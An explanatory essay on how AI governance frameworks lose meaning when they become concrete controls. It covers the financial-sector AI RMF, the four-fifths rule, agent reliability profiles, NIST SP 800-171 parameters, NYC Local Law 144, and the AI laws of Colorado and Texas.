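The firm determines its stage by comparing its practices with statements on six topics: business impact, governance, deployment, AI from third parties, the firm's goals, and the sensitivity of its data. It starts with the statements for the Embedded stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where a statement on any of the six topics fits. One sufficiently advanced use of AI can therefore subject the whole firm to 230 objectives.

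FTI Consulting calls these stages levels of "maturity", which is misleading because they mostly describe how much a firm relies on AI. A bank could be Embedded and still manage its AI badly. The stages also differ from the tiers in the banks' cybersecurity profile, which depend on how much damage a firm's failure would do to others. Under the FS AI RMF, a small lender that lets a model approve loans by itself would have all 230 objectives, while a huge bank with almost no AI would have 21.

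Each control objective belongs to one subcategory, so the 21 objectives at the Initial stage cover at most 21 of NIST's 72 outcomes, leaving at least 51 without one. That loses no meaning if the missing outcomes would never call for action in a firm with so little AI. But suppose a small insurer rates itself Initial because its staff have no AI tools, and doesn't realise that a vendor has added a model to its claims software to flag claims for denial. NIST's outcomes on testing and monitoring would call for action, but the insurer's control objectives might not cover either.

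To avoid this, the insurer needs an inventory of its AI before it answers the questionnaire. Under GOVERN 1.6, NIST calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that reflect the organisation's risk priorities. The FS AI RMF divides this into six control objectives, which range from finding unofficial AI tools to analysing risk across all the AI the firm uses. FTI Consulting points out that the order is circular, because the firm needs the inventory to answer the questionnaire reliably but learns which objectives apply only after answering it. A rough inventory is enough to start with, provided the firm repeats the questionnaire once the inventory has improved.

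FTI illustrates the next step with an imaginary bank that has a customer chatbot and gives all its employees ChatGPT. For the chatbot, the bank would look at objectives on choosing vendors (GV-6.1.1), service agreements (GV-6.2.3), monitoring performance (MS-2.4.1) and responding to incidents (MG-4.1.6). It probably has controls for most of these already. ChatGPT is harder, because one employee might use it to polish an email and another to summarise loan applications. The bank would start with an acceptable-use policy (GV-1.2.3), but staff told only to use AI "responsibly" wouldn't know whether they could paste in a customer's payslip.

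### The AI Lexicon

The Treasury released an AI Lexicon on the same day, with common definitions of terms such as "hallucination", "prompt injection" and "third-party AI risk". American Banker reports that the definitions came from academic publications, government resources and existing standards. The Lexicon is optional, and ZwillGen notes that, by its own terms, it is not meant for interpreting regulations or private contracts. Its definitions are not the Treasury's official views either.

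Shared definitions can prevent some loss of meaning. If a bank asks a vendor to report every hallucination, but the vendor counts only invented quotations, the bank will receive a reassuring report even if the chatbot misstates interest rates. They could avoid this by agreeing on a definition, though they would have to write it into their contract themselves.

But a definition can also narrow a control. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, proposes a definition of "confabulation" as a refinement of "hallucination". The definition covers answers that are wrong but "completely internally consistent". If a chatbot told a customer that a fee was $10, and two sentences later that it was $15, the answer would not count as a confabulation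 because it contradicts itself. Staff who logged only confabulations would leave it out.

### Following GOVERN 1.1 down to a signature

KPMG reproduces the framework's entries for GOVERN 1.1, on legal compliance, and for the first control objective beneath it, GV-1.1.1. Below that level, firms are supposed to adapt the text to their own circumstances. In this table, the risk statement, control and evidence are inventions that show what a bank might write:

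| Step | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| NIST outcome, GOVERN 1.1 | "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." | |
| Risk statement (invented) | The bank pays penalties because it has not kept up with the law on AI. | Narrowed to the bank's own losses |
| Control objective, GV-1.1.1 (condensed) | The organisation identifies and monitors laws, regulations, contractual obligations and sector requirements, builds them into its policies and operations for AI, and verifies continuing compliance as they change. | Added contracts, sector requirements and verification. Dropped the word "understood" |
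| Control (invented) | Every January, the compliance officer updates a register of laws that apply to the bank's AI. | Added a person and a date. Dropped contracts, operations and verification |
| Evidence (invented) | The register, signed and dated. | Dropped any sign that the bank follows the laws |

The risk statement leaves out harm to the people the law protects. A bank whose model unlawfully denies loans could rank that risk as low because it expects no penalty if regulators don't notice, even though the applicants would still be harmed. The framework lets firms tailor the risk statements, so a bank could fix this by including harm to customers in its own.

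GV-1.1.1 improves on NIST's text in most respects. It extends the outcome to contracts and daily operations, and it requires the firm to check that it still complies. The matrix also keeps NIST's wording directly above the new text, which makes omissions easy to find. The new text drops only the word "understood". This may not matter much, since a firm can hardly build a law into its operations without some understanding of it, but a bank could copy a legal phrase into its policy without knowing what the phrase requires.

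Most of the loss of meaning occurs when the bank writes its control. According to KPMG, the FS AI RMF's references include SR 11-7, the bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on models. Two months after the framework came out, the supervisors replaced that guidance with SR 26-2. A compliance officer who updated the register in January 2026 would have had an out-of-date entry from April until the following January, even though the signature was valid. GV-1.1.1 calls for an update when the requirements change, but the control omits this.

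SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, so the bank also had to decide which of its other rules should govern its chatbot. It would have missed the need for this decision if it had only replaced one document number with another in the register.

Summaries of the framework lose text in the same way. A guide for lawyers in Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) repeats the first sentence of GV-1.1.1 almost word for word but omits the second, which covers updating records and verifying compliance. A bank that wrote its control from this summary might never check whether it was following the law. The guide does list GV-1.1.3, on audits and impact assessments to validate compliance, so a careful reader could recover most of the missing duty.

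In a framework with stages, splitting an outcome between objectives can also leave firms at an earlier stage with only part of it. If GV-1.1.1 had no verification clause and GV-1.1.3 applied only to firms at a later stage, firms at the earlier stage would have to know the law but would not have to check that they complied. Writers who split an outcome should compare each stage's list of objectives with the original.

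### What the evidence can prove

The reference guide offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each control objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 examples in all. It runs to more than 400 pages (Mushahwar and Rippe, 2026, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*). KPMG describes the examples as illustrative and advises firms to weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it. A firm that followed every example might still not satisfy a regulator.

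This is reasonable advice, but it leaves the bank with a difficult choice. The easiest evidence to produce is usually a document showing that a policy exists. Mushahwar and Rippe, who are lawyers, expect bank examiners to want more and to ask who owns a control, which system enforces it and what shows that it works. They think a bank will be in a weaker position if its answer is in "a policy binder rather than in a system log".

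A log is better evidence than a policy because staff usually have to do something to produce an entry. But a log can still omit the failures that matter. If the bank's log records only the laws the compliance officer knew about, it won't show which ones the officer missed. An auditor could instead choose ten changes from regulators' announcements, then ask when the bank noticed each one and what it changed in response. The bank could fail this test, and running it wouldn't cost much more than inspecting the signature.

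GV-1.1.1 contains no job titles, and KPMG confirms that the framework has no instructions for particular roles. This suits a framework for both credit unions and multinational banks, whose staff have different jobs. But it also lets a bank copy all 230 objectives into its policies without making anyone responsible for them.

Evidence about one thing can also be used in place of evidence about another. The Cyber Risk Institute recommends that the Financial Stability Board treat governance, testing, monitoring and documentation as the main practical ways to meet its transparency aims, because firms may be unable to show exactly how a complex model reaches an output. Firms often can't show this, and careful testing can reveal a lot about a model that nobody can fully explain. But when a bank uses a credit model to turn down a loan, US lending law entitles the applicant to specific reasons. Excellent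 test results don't give those reasons, though they can support the bank's decision to use the model.

### How the four-fifths rule became a substitute for the law

The best-known proxy in this area comes from employment law. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen applicants for teller jobs. The laws it must follow under GOVERN 1.1 include the law on disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a group with a protected trait, such as race or sex. GV-1.1.3 calls for procedures to validate compliance, and the obvious candidate is a simple calculation.

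The calculation is the four-fifths rule. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. For each group, the employer divides the selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest:

ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate

The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If the bank selects 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, and the bank fails the check. If it instead selects 49.2 percent of the second group, the ratio is 0.82 and the bank passes.

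The bank can pass even when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 60 and 49.2 percent, it would have selected 600 people from one group and 492 from the other. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap that large would appear in far fewer than one in 10,000 samples. The bank would still pass if the gap arose because the AI favoured applicants who played team sports, which has nothing to do with working as a teller.

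When groups are small, by contrast, the bank can fail because of a gap that could easily be chance. If it selects 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from another, a gap of three people, the ratio is 0.75. Selecting one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.83.

The result also depends on whether the bank counts approvals or rejections. The 1978 guidelines cover employment, but a bank could apply the same arithmetic to loans. Suppose it approves 96 percent of one group and 80 percent of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.83, which passes. But the bank rejects 4 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, so members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

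A bank can even pass by treating people worse. If the two groups' rates are 60 and 45 percent, it could cut the higher rate to 56 percent, which raises the ratio to just over 0.8. If the group with the higher rate has 1,000 people, forty more of them would lose their chance of a job, and nobody in the other group would gain one.

### What disparate-impact law requires

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, doesn't contain a ratio. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a suitable alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

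The four-fifths rule helps only with the first of these questions, and doesn't fully answer it. The *Uniform Guidelines* say that smaller differences can count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant, and that larger differences may not count when the numbers are too small. Passing or failing the check therefore doesn't establish whether a bank is acting lawfully.

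The law also applies to individual steps in a selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54 percent of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with about 80 percent of white candidates. The state later promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that this made up for the test. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the test had still excluded individual candidates. A bank that calculated the ratio only for its final hires could similarly overlook a disparity in its AI screening.

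NIST warns in its background notes on GOVERN 1.1, which myctrl.tools reproduces, that the law does not apply disparate-impact tests uniformly. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. This made a federal case against the bank less likely, but applicants can still sue because an executive order can't repeal Title VII.

### The case against the rule, and for it

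In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise computer scientists' use of the rule, arguing that researchers turned one part of discrimination law into a metric and named the metric "disparate impact". Popular software for checking AI fairness then included it. An engineer who sees "disparate impact: pass" could reasonably think that the software has answered a legal question, when it has only divided one number by another.

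The strongest defence of the ratio is that the agencies never meant it to answer that question. In guidance from 1979, they described it as a rule of thumb for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, and said it was not a legal definition. It is useful for deciding where to look first because a small bank can calculate it without a statistician, two people with the same data will get the same answer, and managers can't easily dismiss a ratio of 0.5.

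More sophisticated tests don't remove the problem either. With 100,000 people in each group, selection rates of 60 and 59 percent differ significantly, although the difference may be too small to matter much in practice. A significance test helps rule out chance, and the ratio indicates the size of the gap, but neither shows the bank whether team sports are relevant to the job.

The bank should therefore keep the simple test, but use it only to start an investigation, not to end one. A ratio below 0.8 would require an explanation within a fixed time. Whatever the ratio was, the bank would also review whether its criteria were job-related. This takes more work than calculating a ratio, because someone who understands a teller's work has to read the criteria.

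### Reliability profiles for AI agents

Selection rates concern a single decision that the bank makes repeatedly, but an AI agent can take many kinds of action, and what it can do changes when the bank gives it a new tool or password. Hsu and colleagues try to make the evidence about an agent as specific as the agent's permissions in their proposal for agent reliability profiles, a working draft dated September 2026.

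Each profile supports one claim: that a particular agent works reliably within its stated limits. Those limits are the scope S(D) described earlier. The complete profile of a deployment *D* is

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence and where it came from. F is a set of floors, or minimum performance standards. V is how long the claim is valid and what would void it. I identifies the issuer, agent, method and signatures.

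What makes this more than a form to fill in is that every part of the scope comes with a way to fail:

| Part of the scope | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Approval logs show that people accept the agent's requests by reflex |
| Setting | The agent carries on after leaving the setting it is meant for |
| Actions | The agent's permissions allow a kind of action outside the permitted list |
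| Controls | A documented control is missing from the running system |

The test for autonomy addresses a common weakness in human oversight, which is that people may approve requests without reading them. If a bank's log shows that an employee approved all 400 of an agent's requests last week, the employee may have read them all and found nothing wrong, or may have clicked "approve" without reading. The bank can't always tell which from the log alone, but it could find out by slipping in a few requests that any attentive person would refuse.

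The floors prevent good average results from hiding a dangerous failure. Suppose a loan agent completes 98 percent of its files correctly, enough to meet an ordinary accuracy target of 95 percent, but sometimes writes to the wrong customer's record. If the bank has set a safety floor that forbids this, the agent can't have a profile.

Hsu and colleagues also make the evidence expire when the system changes. A new model, an extra tool, wider access or a weaker control can narrow or void the profile. By contrast, a bank that reviewed its AI policies every January could give an agent permission to move money in February and keep the old evidence on file until the next review, eleven months later.

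There are three levels of assurance. At Level 1 the bank compiles its own evidence, at Level 2 it tests the agent in its working environment, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. This lets a bank spend little on a harmless agent and more on a risky one. But a customer or board member may see that an agent "has a profile" and not ask which level it reached.

If staff built an agent that exceeded its platform's baseline profile, that one case would disprove the baseline profile's claim and void the profiles of all the other agents that relied on that profile. This is drastic, but a shared template that gives agents too much access could create the same fault in thousands of them on the same day, and separate profiles might not reveal it.

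The evidence for all this is thin so far. The draft's abstract mentions a method of evaluation and a staged programme for putting the profiles into practice but reports no trial results. Hsu and colleagues show that banks already use agents widely. At DBS, for instance, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Such wide use is a good reason to want better evidence about agents, but it doesn't show that the profiles would provide it.

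One aim of the vocabulary is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same way. This would be easy to test. Two banks could each write a profile of the same loan agent without consulting each other, then compare the results. If one classified the agent as T2, where a person approves every material action, and the other as T3, where the agent asks for help only when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard, the vocabulary would need more work before regulators could use it to compare banks.

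### Rules for writing a control

The failures above suggest some rules for anyone who has to turn an outcome into a control:

- *Work from the original text.* The summary of GV-1.1.1 for lawyers left out verification. Even KPMG's list of references gives the AI RMF 1.0 the number AI 600-1, which belongs to NIST's generative AI profile.
- *Account for every important word.* "Understood" disappeared between GOVERN 1.1 and GV-1.1.1. The writer should find each such word in the control or record why it is missing.
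- *Say who could be harmed.* The invented risk statement mentioned only penalties, so a bank could ignore unlawful rejections that nobody was likely to punish.
- *Tie the control to events as well as dates.* The January review missed the replacement of SR 11-7 in April, and an annual review could miss an agent's new permissions for almost a year.
- *Ask for evidence that could have come out badly.* The compliance officer can sign an incomplete register, and an employee can approve 400 requests without reading them.
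- *Let a number start an investigation, but don't let it finish one.* The bank that favoured team sports passed the four-fifths rule.
- *Calculate the number another way before relying on it.* The lender's approvals looked acceptable until someone counted the rejections.
- *Set floors for failures that an average could hide.* The loan agent was right 98 percent of the time and still changed the wrong customers' records.

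The bank could rewrite its register control along these lines. Within 30 days of a change in any law, contract or supervisory text that applies to its AI, the head of compliance would write down what the change requires of each affected system and whom it protects. The system's owner would then make any necessary changes or explain why none were needed, and internal audit would test the result. As evidence, the auditors would pick ten changes from outside sources each year and record what the bank did about each one, including any it missed. Under this control, the bank would have had to decide what to do about its chatbot by the end of May 2026.

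## How much is left to the people who apply the profile

Even the bank's rewritten control leaves choices open. The head of compliance has to judge whether a new law applies to the bank's AI, and the system's owner can decide that no change is necessary. Writers can't remove all such discretion, because they can't foresee every system and situation. But they can separate four kinds of choice:

- *Scope*: does the text apply to this system at all?
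- *Meaning*: what do its words refer to?
- *Threshold*: how much, how often or how soon?
- *Waiver*: may the firm accept a shortfall?

One sentence can contain all four. Suppose the electricity profile has this control, with the open choices in italics:

> If the *performance* of a *high-risk* AI system falls *significantly*, the company *promptly* takes the system *out of service*, unless *management accepts the risk*.

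Two companies adopt the control and use the same storm-switching system. On a normal day, operators at both companies reject 3 percent of its recommendations. During a bad storm one night, they reject 9 percent.

| Open choice | Kind | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Scope | Any system that advises on power lines | Only systems that move switches without a person's approval |
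| Performance | Meaning | How many recommendations operators reject | How much of the time the software is running |
| Out of service | Meaning | The advice disappears from the screen | The advice stays on the screen with a warning |
| Significantly | Threshold | Rejections rise by 5 percentage points | Rejections rise by 10 percentage points |
| Promptly | Threshold | Within an hour | Within two working days |
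| Management accepts the risk | Waiver | The chief engineer, in writing, for one day | The shift supervisor, for as long as necessary |

Company A's operators are switching lines by hand within the hour. Company B's operators are still looking at the system's advice the next morning, and B can tell an auditor that it complied. Any one of B's six choices could have produced this result. B's reading of "performance" is hard to defend, since software can run all night while giving terrible advice, but a sensible manager might have made the other five choices.

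The control forces a company to act only if all four kinds of choice come out in favour of acting. Suppose a company takes the strict view on each kind 80 percent of the time, and the four answers are independent. The chance that it acts is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

So a company that is usually strict would still fail to act more often than not. The answers are probably not independent, though, because a company cautious about one question tends to be cautious about the others, which would raise the chance that it acts.

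The four kinds also leave different amounts of evidence. A threshold is a number an auditor can look up, and a waiver may have a signature. But a decision that a system is out of scope often leaves no evidence, because companies rarely keep records for a control they think doesn't apply.

### Blanks that somebody must fill

NIST's security controls use organisation-defined parameters for thresholds, which are blanks that somebody has to fill in. NIST added such blanks to SP 800-171, the requirements for defence contractors, in Revision 3, published in May 2024.

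The requirement on failed logons shows the difference. In Revision 2 it reads "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts", which a contractor could satisfy with a limit of 1,000. The new version, which CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* reproduces, has a blank for the number of consecutive failures and another for the period they fall in. The contractor's system must then respond in one or more of five ways, such as locking the account for a time (a third blank), delaying the next attempt or notifying an administrator. The five responses can be combined in 31 ways, not counting the choice of numbers for the blanks.

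The new wording mostly leaves the same choices open as the old one, but it can seem to leave more open because it makes them visible. Someone reading "limit" may not notice that a number is missing, which is easy to see when the text has an empty bracket.

NIST expects federal agencies to fill in the brackets, as *DoD Publishes Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST SP 800-171 Rev. 3* (Nagel and Desai, 2025) explains. Defense Department officials objected to this while NIST was still drafting. In *Comment Template for Initial Public Draft of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*, Mason (2023) argued that the blanks would leave the document "neither a standard nor scalable", since each agency could choose its own values for its own contracts. A contractor that worked for several agencies might then need several sets of rules for the same computers.

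Guissanie (2024), also writing for the department, wanted contractors to choose the values. NIST could suggest an acceptable range, and agencies could review each contractor's security plan and raise any concerns. This would have ruled out a limit of 1,000 and still let contractors adapt to local circumstances, but agencies would have had to read a great many plans.

In April 2025 the department instead set the values for all its contractors. For example, contractors must disable inactive accounts within 90 days, according to CompliancePoint's *Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST 800-171 r3*. The department consulted its own offices, other agencies and research centres, and in some cases industry.

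Setting values centrally has clear advantages. A contractor with ten contracts from the department needs only one set of values, and an assessor can check each setting against a number. Nagel and Desai expect the values to prevent "hodgepodge implementation".

One number, however, has to suit both a shipbuilder and a machine shop with twelve employees. Ninety days may be too long for a firm whose temporary staff leave every week, and a nuisance for one whose engineers return each summer. A firm that would be safer with 30 days also has less reason to choose 30 once 90 is officially enough. The values are consistent only within one department, so Mason's contractor could still face different numbers from another agency.

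There is no practical experience yet to settle the matter. In January 2026, training slides from DARPA (2026), the department's research agency, still listed Revision 2 as the version used in the department's certification programme. According to the National Law Review, the department announced plans in July to move the programme to Revision 3. It suspended the programme's second phase the same month, although the DoD CIO, the department's information office, says that contractors must still assess themselves.

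The AI RMF also leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in, but doesn't mark them with brackets. One is the risk tolerance in MAP 1.5, which nobody outside the organisation has to set or limit. NIST also lets users decide which gaps to close first, based on their own needs. A company can therefore choose a high tolerance, give its gaps a low priority and still follow the framework.

A sector profile could use brackets to mark values that each company sets within a limit. For example, the electricity profile might require that an operator be able to take the AI system out of switching decisions within "[time set by the company, at most five minutes]". A company with remote substations could then choose four minutes, and one with a modern control room could choose thirty seconds.

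Setting a central value works for times because a minute is the same everywhere. It works less well for AI performance. Every contractor counts failed logons in the same way, but a model that is 95 percent accurate on one company's mild winter may be worse than one that is 85 percent accurate on another's hurricanes. A sector group that wants a central value for accuracy first has to agree on a common test, or each company will be free to choose what the number measures.

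### Employers who decide whether a law covers them

Even a text that specifies every threshold has no effect on a system that its owner considers out of scope. In the financial sector's AI framework, a firm's own answers to a questionnaire determine whether it has 21 control objectives or 230. Defence contractors have a similar choice under SP 800-171, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). A contractor can limit the requirements to part of its network by keeping the government's information there and isolating it from the rest.

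The contractor's choice is easier to defend because isolating the information changes the risk and an assessor can inspect the firewall. A bank doesn't change the risk just by describing its AI as less important.

New York City has tried letting firms decide whether their tools are covered by a binding law. Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers that use one must have it tested for bias every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

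The city's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. A tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the results as a determined applicant might. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

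| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody outside the firms knows how many employers used tools that the law covers, so the figures don't show that the roughly 95 percent without a published report broke the law. The 14 published reports would represent about 5 percent of the employers covered if all 267 with jobs in the city used such tools, and 100 percent if only those 14 did. The study's term for this is "null compliance", which means that an investigator who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer had to publish anything.

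The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. The right-hand column below is a rough legal reading and not part of the study:

| Reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
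| It had an audit and decided not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Not by doing that, but it still has to publish the audit |
| It posted the document somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the study's invitation, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't really covered.

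Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Employers have a reason to interpret the scope narrowly. The law sets no minimum result for the audit, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The highest penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that not publishing an audit would cost less.

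The published results fit this explanation. Of 386 ratios in the audit reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, although the auditors were giving their impressions rather than measurements.

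In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

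The department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. It's also hard for applicants to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it exists.

The two reviews show that the department missed problems in documents it could see. According to DLA Piper, both reviews covered only audits that companies had posted, so they reveal little about employers that had decided the law didn't cover them. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. These could help it judge whether the law covers an employer, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the recruiter relies on the score.

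*Null Compliance* recommends defining scope by what a tool is for. The law would then cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims to do with it. Some employers would have to audit tools that hardly affect anyone, and they would lose an incentive to rely less on such tools. A less burdensome remedy would be for a profile to make each firm list the systems it has excluded and why. An auditor could then check whether the reasons were true, which is impossible when the firm records nothing.

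### Whether firms end up writing the rule

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a more general reason to worry about discretion. In *Working Law* (2016), which draws on decades of research into employment discrimination, she argued that firms' own ways of complying come to define what the law requires. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law is vague about what compliance involves. Title VII forbids discrimination, but it doesn't tell employers which policies or offices to have.
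2. Employers want to show that they obey the law, so they create things people can see, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Lawyers and personnel staff recommend them, and firms copy one another.
3. Managers run these procedures with managers' aims in mind. They may treat a complaint about discrimination as a personality clash, for example, and try to smooth it over.
4. Once most large employers have the same procedures, lawyers and judges begin to see them as what a lawful employer has.
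5. Judges then infer that an employer treated people fairly because it had the procedures, without asking whether they worked.

If all five premises are true, employers have partly written the rule that judges apply to them.

The fifth premise has the most direct evidence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that this kind of deference became more common over time. The study measures how judges reasoned but not how employers behaved. If the grievance procedures worked well, deferring to them did little harm. The argument therefore also depends on the third premise, which will hold for some employers and not others.

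The first two premises fit AI profiles well. The AI RMF is vague about who should do what, and a bank can more easily show an examiner that it has an AI policy or committee than that its system treats customers fairly. The fourth is plausible, since more than 100 financial firms helped write their sector's framework. The fifth is mostly a prediction, because courts have had few chances to decide whether a firm with an AI profile took proper care. Bank examiners and auditors could make that judgment sooner, and they can at least ask to see the system.

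Defenders of principles-based regulation argue that fixed rules are worse. Julia Black, a British legal scholar, sets out their case and its limits in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Her main example is the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, which required firms to treat customers fairly and let the firms decide much of the detail.

The case for leaving judgment to firms is strong where they know more than the regulator. A detailed rule covers only the situations its writers thought of, so it will be too strict in some cases and won't cover others. It also encourages firms to obey its wording while defeating its purpose. The electricity company, for example, could pass the accuracy test on last winter's storms with a system that its own engineers expected to fail in a hurricane. The company would have no such excuse under a principle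 that the system must be safe in the conditions it will face, and its engineers know those conditions better than anyone in Washington.

Black also explains why this may not work. Firms that can't predict how a regulator will interpret a principle may become cautious, copy one another or ask for guidance, which they then treat as rules. This is close to Edelman's second premise, and it means principles may not produce the local judgement that is supposed to justify them. Regulators also have to enforce principles for firms to take them seriously, but if they punish honest misjudgements, firms will demand detailed rules. The approach also needs trust between regulators and firms, which may not exist at the start. Hector Sants, the authority's chief executive, said after the financial crisis that principles don't work with people who have no principles.

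Local knowledge justifies some kinds of discretion better than others. An electricity company's operators know what rejection rate is normal in a storm, so it makes sense to let the company set the threshold for that rate within a range. Judging whether the profile covers a system also requires the company's knowledge of how the system works. But deciding that the profile doesn't apply can save the company the entire cost of complying, and a waiver can save it the cost of fixing a problem. Somebody outside the team that runs the system should therefore be able to see and overturn decisions on scope and waivers.

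### When following a framework becomes a defence

Discretion matters more when a law rewards firms for following a voluntary framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, required firms that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care. They could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A firm could therefore have used a risk tolerance it had chosen itself as part of its evidence that it had been careful.

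That provision is due to be repealed. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk-management programme and the special defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Losing the defences matters less to firms because the law also drops the main duty they protected against.

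The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires firms to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job or loan. If the decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. Complying with the bill is no defence to breaking any other law.

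Firms still have to decide whether the law covers them, but the test is stricter than New York's. Under the Colorado bill, a system has a material influence if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Suppose a bank, when hiring, gives 40 percent of the weight to an interview, 30 percent to references and 30 percent to an AI score, and never lets the score overrule the rest. New York's law would not cover the score, because the interview counts for more, but the Colorado bill would if the score affected who got the job.

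The bill also lets Colorado's attorney general clarify "materially influence" with examples, presumptions and objective indicators. This division of labour is sensible because the legislature sets the principle and an official who will see many cases can narrow the choices later.

The bill also leaves other choices to the firm. A firm must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the firm itself is the first to judge whether that exempts it. But the bill is unusually specific about what the review involves. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must not default to the system's output. An employee who approved recommendations without reading them would not qualify.

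Texas has kept a defence based on NIST's work, but following the AI RMF is not enough on its own to qualify. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a court can't hold a firm liable if the firm discovers its own violation in certain ways. An internal review counts only if the firm "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A firm that discovers the violation through testing or outside feedback doesn't need to follow a framework.

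The clause contains several of the choices in the electricity control:

- *Scope.* The statute doesn't say who has to recognise a framework. The AI RMF would surely qualify, but a profile that an electricity association published last month might not.
- *Meaning.* It is unclear how a firm complies with a document made up of suggestions. A bank with a conventional credit model would also find that much of the generative AI profile has nothing to do with its system.
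- *Threshold.* "Substantially" could mean most of the suggested actions, or only the ones that matter for the violation in question.

Colorado's 2024 act was stricter on two of these points. To use its defence, a firm had to cure the violation as well as discover it, and an alternative framework had to be at least substantially equivalent to the ones the act named. The Texas clause on discovery contains neither condition. A separate section of the Texas law gives firms 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, and no case can begin until that period ends.

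Edelman's argument has some force here because the Texas statute gives legal weight to the existence of a compliance programme. A court could read "substantially complies" strictly and ask whether the programme works. It could also accept written policies and the minutes of a review committee as sufficient, and other firms would then have good reason to produce the same documents.

The defence may matter less in practice than this suggests. Texas law already presumes that firms took reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, and only the attorney general can bring a case under the chapter. Several prohibitions also depend on intent. A bank breaks the rule on discrimination only if it intends to discriminate unlawfully, and few internal reviews will find that it did. Disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent.

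The clause also refers to the "most recent version" of the generative AI profile. If NIST removes some of the profile's suggested actions after revising the AI RMF, firms in Texas will have less to do to qualify for the defence, without any vote in the Texas Legislature.

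## Whether catastrophic risk survives the translation

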